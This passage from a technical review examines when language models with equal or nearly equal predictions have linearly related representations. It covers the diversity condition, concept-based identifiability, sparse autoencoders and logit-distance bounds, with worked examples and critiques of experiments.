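The argument requires m linearly independent differences in each model, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This takes at least m + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000 tokens and a representation with 768 coordinates. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because the probability that randomly initialised token vectors are exactly dependent is zero. Differences that are almost dependent also satisfy the condition, but then A can turn a tiny disagreement in the predictions into a large one in the representations.

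### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "walk", "walks" and "walked", and two models have the following vectors.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Token "walk" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Token "walks" | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Token "walked" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Context "Every morning the dog" | (4, 2) | (2, 0) |

In both models the logits are 0, 4 and 2, so both give "walk" a probability of 1.6%, "walks" 86.7% and "walked" 11.7%. For any context, equal predictions require 2f₁′ + f₂′ = f₁ and f₁′ + f₂′ = f₂, so

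f₁′ = f₁ − f₂ and f₂′ = 2f₂ − f₁.

In the first model, one coordinate gives the log-odds of "walks" against "walk", and the other gives the log-odds of "walked" against "walk". In the second model, the first coordinate compares "walks" with "walked", and the second has no simple interpretation. Both models make the same predictions, so no amount of text could favour one over the other. The vectors for "walks" and "walked" are at right angles in the first model and about 18 degrees apart in the second, so the predictions determine neither what the coordinates mean nor the angles between vectors.

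They do determine what a linear function can compute from the representation. If w·f(x) is a score for some concept, the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give the same score when applied to f′(x). A linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a concept from the representation, can therefore be equally accurate on both models.

The theorem only compares two models with each other, not with true concepts, so it needs neither invertibility nor determinism. Both models may represent something that no person would recognise as a concept. The result for clusters on a sphere in the previous section uses the same comparison of log-odds, but recovers the true factors by adding assumptions about how the data arise.

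Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They measured how well linear maps could align the representations of each pair of models, at the last layer and at three earlier ones. The last layers aligned best, as one would expect, since the theorem covers only the last layer. But the four models make different predictions and their representations have different numbers of coordinates, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

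### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Researchers have often found that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) ask which of these linear patterns must appear in every model with the same predictions.

Marconato and colleagues first drop the diversity condition and allow the models to have different numbers of coordinates. If every context in the example above gets a third coordinate, and all three tokens have a zero there, the new coordinate could contain the square of the sentence length or a random number without changing any prediction. They prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect the logits. The remaining parts can differ in any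 way, including nonlinearly.

Their main example of a shared property concerns a question q appended to a text s. For instance, s might be "All roads lead to Rome" and q "What is the written language?". A model represents the question linearly if there are a matrix B and a vector b such that

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + b for every text s.

The full definition requires this only in the directions that distinguish the relevant answers. If this condition holds, a linear probe on f(s) can give the relative probabilities of those answers before the model reads the question.

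When the diversity condition holds, substituting f′ = A f shows why an equivalent model has the same property:

f′(s followed by q) = A B A⁻¹ f′(s) + A b.

Even without diversity, if the directions involved all lie in the parts that affect the logits, either every model with these predictions represents the question linearly or none does.

The guarantee is weaker for parallel differences between tokens, which have to stay parallel only within the part that affects the logits. If the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel there to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest", the log-odds of the first pair must be a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the second in every context. This is unlikely to hold exactly in a good language model, because the text "Repeat this word: luckiest" should sharply change the second log-odds but not the first. The theorem doesn't cover approximate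 parallelism, which is what people observe.

Marconato and colleagues note that plots of the main directions of variation often show parallel vectors, even though large distortions in the unused parts of the representations could hide them. They suggest that diversity may happen to hold in these models, or that the architecture or training procedure favours representations without such distortions.

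None of this depends on what the tokens mean. Marconato and colleagues note that the differences between meaningless strings could also be parallel. To say that a model has learned a concept, we need an account of how concepts produce text.

### Text generated from discrete concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, provide such an account. They assume that a vector c of discrete concepts, such as topic and sentiment, generates both the context and the next token:

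p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) · p(y | c) · p(c).

The concepts may depend on each other in any way. Determinism no longer holds, since the same concepts can lead to different tokens. Text also need not reveal all its concepts. For example, a sentence may give no sign of the speaker's intent.

Once c is known, the context says nothing more about the next token. Bayes' rule then gives, for any c that x and y allow,

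log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues average this equation over p(c | y) and subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀. The left side becomes (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x), as in the proof of Roeder and colleagues. Solving for f(x) gives

f(x) = A · [log p(c | x)]_c + b − remainder,

where the square brackets contain one log-probability for every possible concept vector. The matrix A and the vector b do not depend on the context, but the remainder does. For it to be small, Liu and colleagues need the following conditions in addition to diversity:

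- Context and next token together almost determine the concepts, so that ε = 1 − max_c p(c | x, y) approaches 0.
- The distributions p(c | y) for the tokens in the proof are so similar that their total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|.
- For every c, log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y₀) differ by at most δ, which also approaches 0.

The first condition replaces exact invertibility with near invertibility, so it is a smaller step than dropping the assumption altogether.

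The third is more restrictive than it looks. By Bayes' rule, the difference it limits is

log [p(y | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)].

The first term does not depend on the context, so the log-odds of the two tokens can change by at most 2δ between contexts. If "walks" and "walk" are two of the tokens in the proof and δ = 0.1, their relative odds could differ by a factor of at most 1.22 between "Every morning the dog" and "Every morning the dogs". These log-odds also determine f(x), so with fixed token vectors the representation would hardly depend on the context as δ approaches 0. The condition would be weaker if it applied only to relevant concept vectors, as Liu and colleagues explain it, but the remainder averages over every concept vector compatible with the token, so bounding it would take a different argument.

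The equation with the remainder is still exact, but we cannot recover the concepts by inverting A. With 30 binary concepts, the brackets contain about a billion log-probabilities, while f(x) has at most a few thousand coordinates in typical models.

### Experiments with simulated and real text

In simulations, Liu and colleagues generated binary data from random networks of concepts and trained models to predict hidden parts of the data from the rest. A linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately when more observed variables provided more information about them. This fits the idea that recovery improves as the data come closer to invertibility.

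The experiment on real language models used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one binary concept. It compared the direction between the two representations in each pair with the weights of a linear classifier trained for each concept. In models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families, each classifier's weights aligned with the direction for its own concept much more than with the others. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the classifiers were trained on the same representations that gave the directions, so some alignment was almost guaranteed. Any model that separates the concepts linearly could also show the same pattern.

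Liu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, stands for one concept. Liu and colleagues trained four types of SAE on Pythia models and, for each concept, found the feature that correlated best with a linear classifier's probability. For all four types, the correlations were below 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, even though only the best feature for each concept was counted.

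### Whether sparsity can separate the concepts

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a version of the approximation with far fewer terms. They argue that f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts if the context alone almost determines every concept. For 30 binary concepts, this version has 60 terms instead of a billion. They acknowledge that many different sets of concepts could still produce the same representation, so they also assume that only a few concepts are active in each context. They report better results than SAEs on several language models, but warn that with limited data, several sparse solutions may fit equally well, including some that capture only noise.

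In the previous section, sparsity helped by limiting the number of factors behind each task or class. SAEs instead limit the number of active features in each context, which does not by itself make the features unique. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the common TopK type, which keeps only the k largest activations, is not identifiable by the paper's definition. Changes to the architecture and the training penalty brought the SAEs closer to identifiability, and the paper includes a theorem on when both the directions and their activations are nearly unique. Both matter because two SAEs with similar directions can still activate them in different contexts.

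*Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes that sparse latent variables generate the data. With enough neurons, an optimal encoder recovers these variables up to a linear map. If activations must also be non-negative and have limited energy, each neuron corresponds to a single variable. With too few neurons, the variables are spread across several of them.

A theorem in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) assumes that a hierarchy of discrete concepts produces the text. If two such hierarchies satisfy certain conditions and give the same distribution of text, their concepts agree up to a relabelling of the values. The proof works upwards from the text, using statistical dependencies to find which variables share a concept. This result is much closer to the identifiability of digits than identifiability up to a linear map is. But the theorem doesn't involve a network's representation,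 so it doesn't show that a network trained on next tokens has a separate coordinate for each concept.

### From equal to nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained language models never make exactly the same predictions. They also can't match the true distribution of text exactly if some continuations never occur, because the formula above gives every token a positive probability. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), they don't have to match it, as long as the model family contains a unique best approximation to it. But both models would still have to reach that approximation.

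*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the minimum, does not guarantee similar representations, because KL divergence gives little weight to rare tokens. Suppose one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, and another lowers the last to 0.000001 and adds the difference to the first. The KL divergence is only about 0.0004, but the log-odds between the last two tokens have changed by 4.6. The linear map in the proof of Roeder and colleagues depends on such log-odds.

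In the construction's first model, the context representations form clusters, each close to the vector of its most likely token. A second model rearranges the clusters together with their token vectors, so each context keeps its most likely token but the clusters have different neighbours. Lengthening the token vectors raises the probability of the most likely token in both models without changing the context representations.

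| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The last column is the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates the representations perfectly. The representations remain almost unrelated even as the predictions become almost identical.

Nielsen and colleagues found a milder version of this in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one model, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a linear similarity of only 0.55. But the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the predictions were not close. The representations also had only two coordinates, which leaves little room for ten classes.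 The experiment shows that similar performance does not guarantee similar representations, but it does not show that the extreme cases in the theorem arise in practice. In separate experiments on simulated data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

The 2025 paper also defines a stricter distance between predictions, based on how differences in log-probability vary. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2mε, where m is the number of coordinates and values near 1 mean almost no similarity. With 768 coordinates, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. For the CIFAR-10 models, ε was about 1.55.

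*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits, after centring them at zero for each context. A small distance guarantees that the models' representations are approximately related by a linear map, though the guarantee weakens if the logits barely vary in one of the m directions. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) likewise uses agreement between logits to bound differences in how strongly each input token influences the prediction.

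The KL divergence can control the logit distance only if no probability is too small. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Guaranteeing even a logit distance below 1 would require a KL divergence below about 0.00000004.

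In distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher, the choice of distance affects what the student learns. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence and others to minimise a version of the logit distance. On image data, the students trained with the logit distance preserved more of the teacher's linear structure, including concepts that linear probes could read from its representation. A student trained with the KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose these concepts. Ordinary training on text cannot simply switch to the logit distance, because text shows only which token came next and doesn't provide logits for every possible token.
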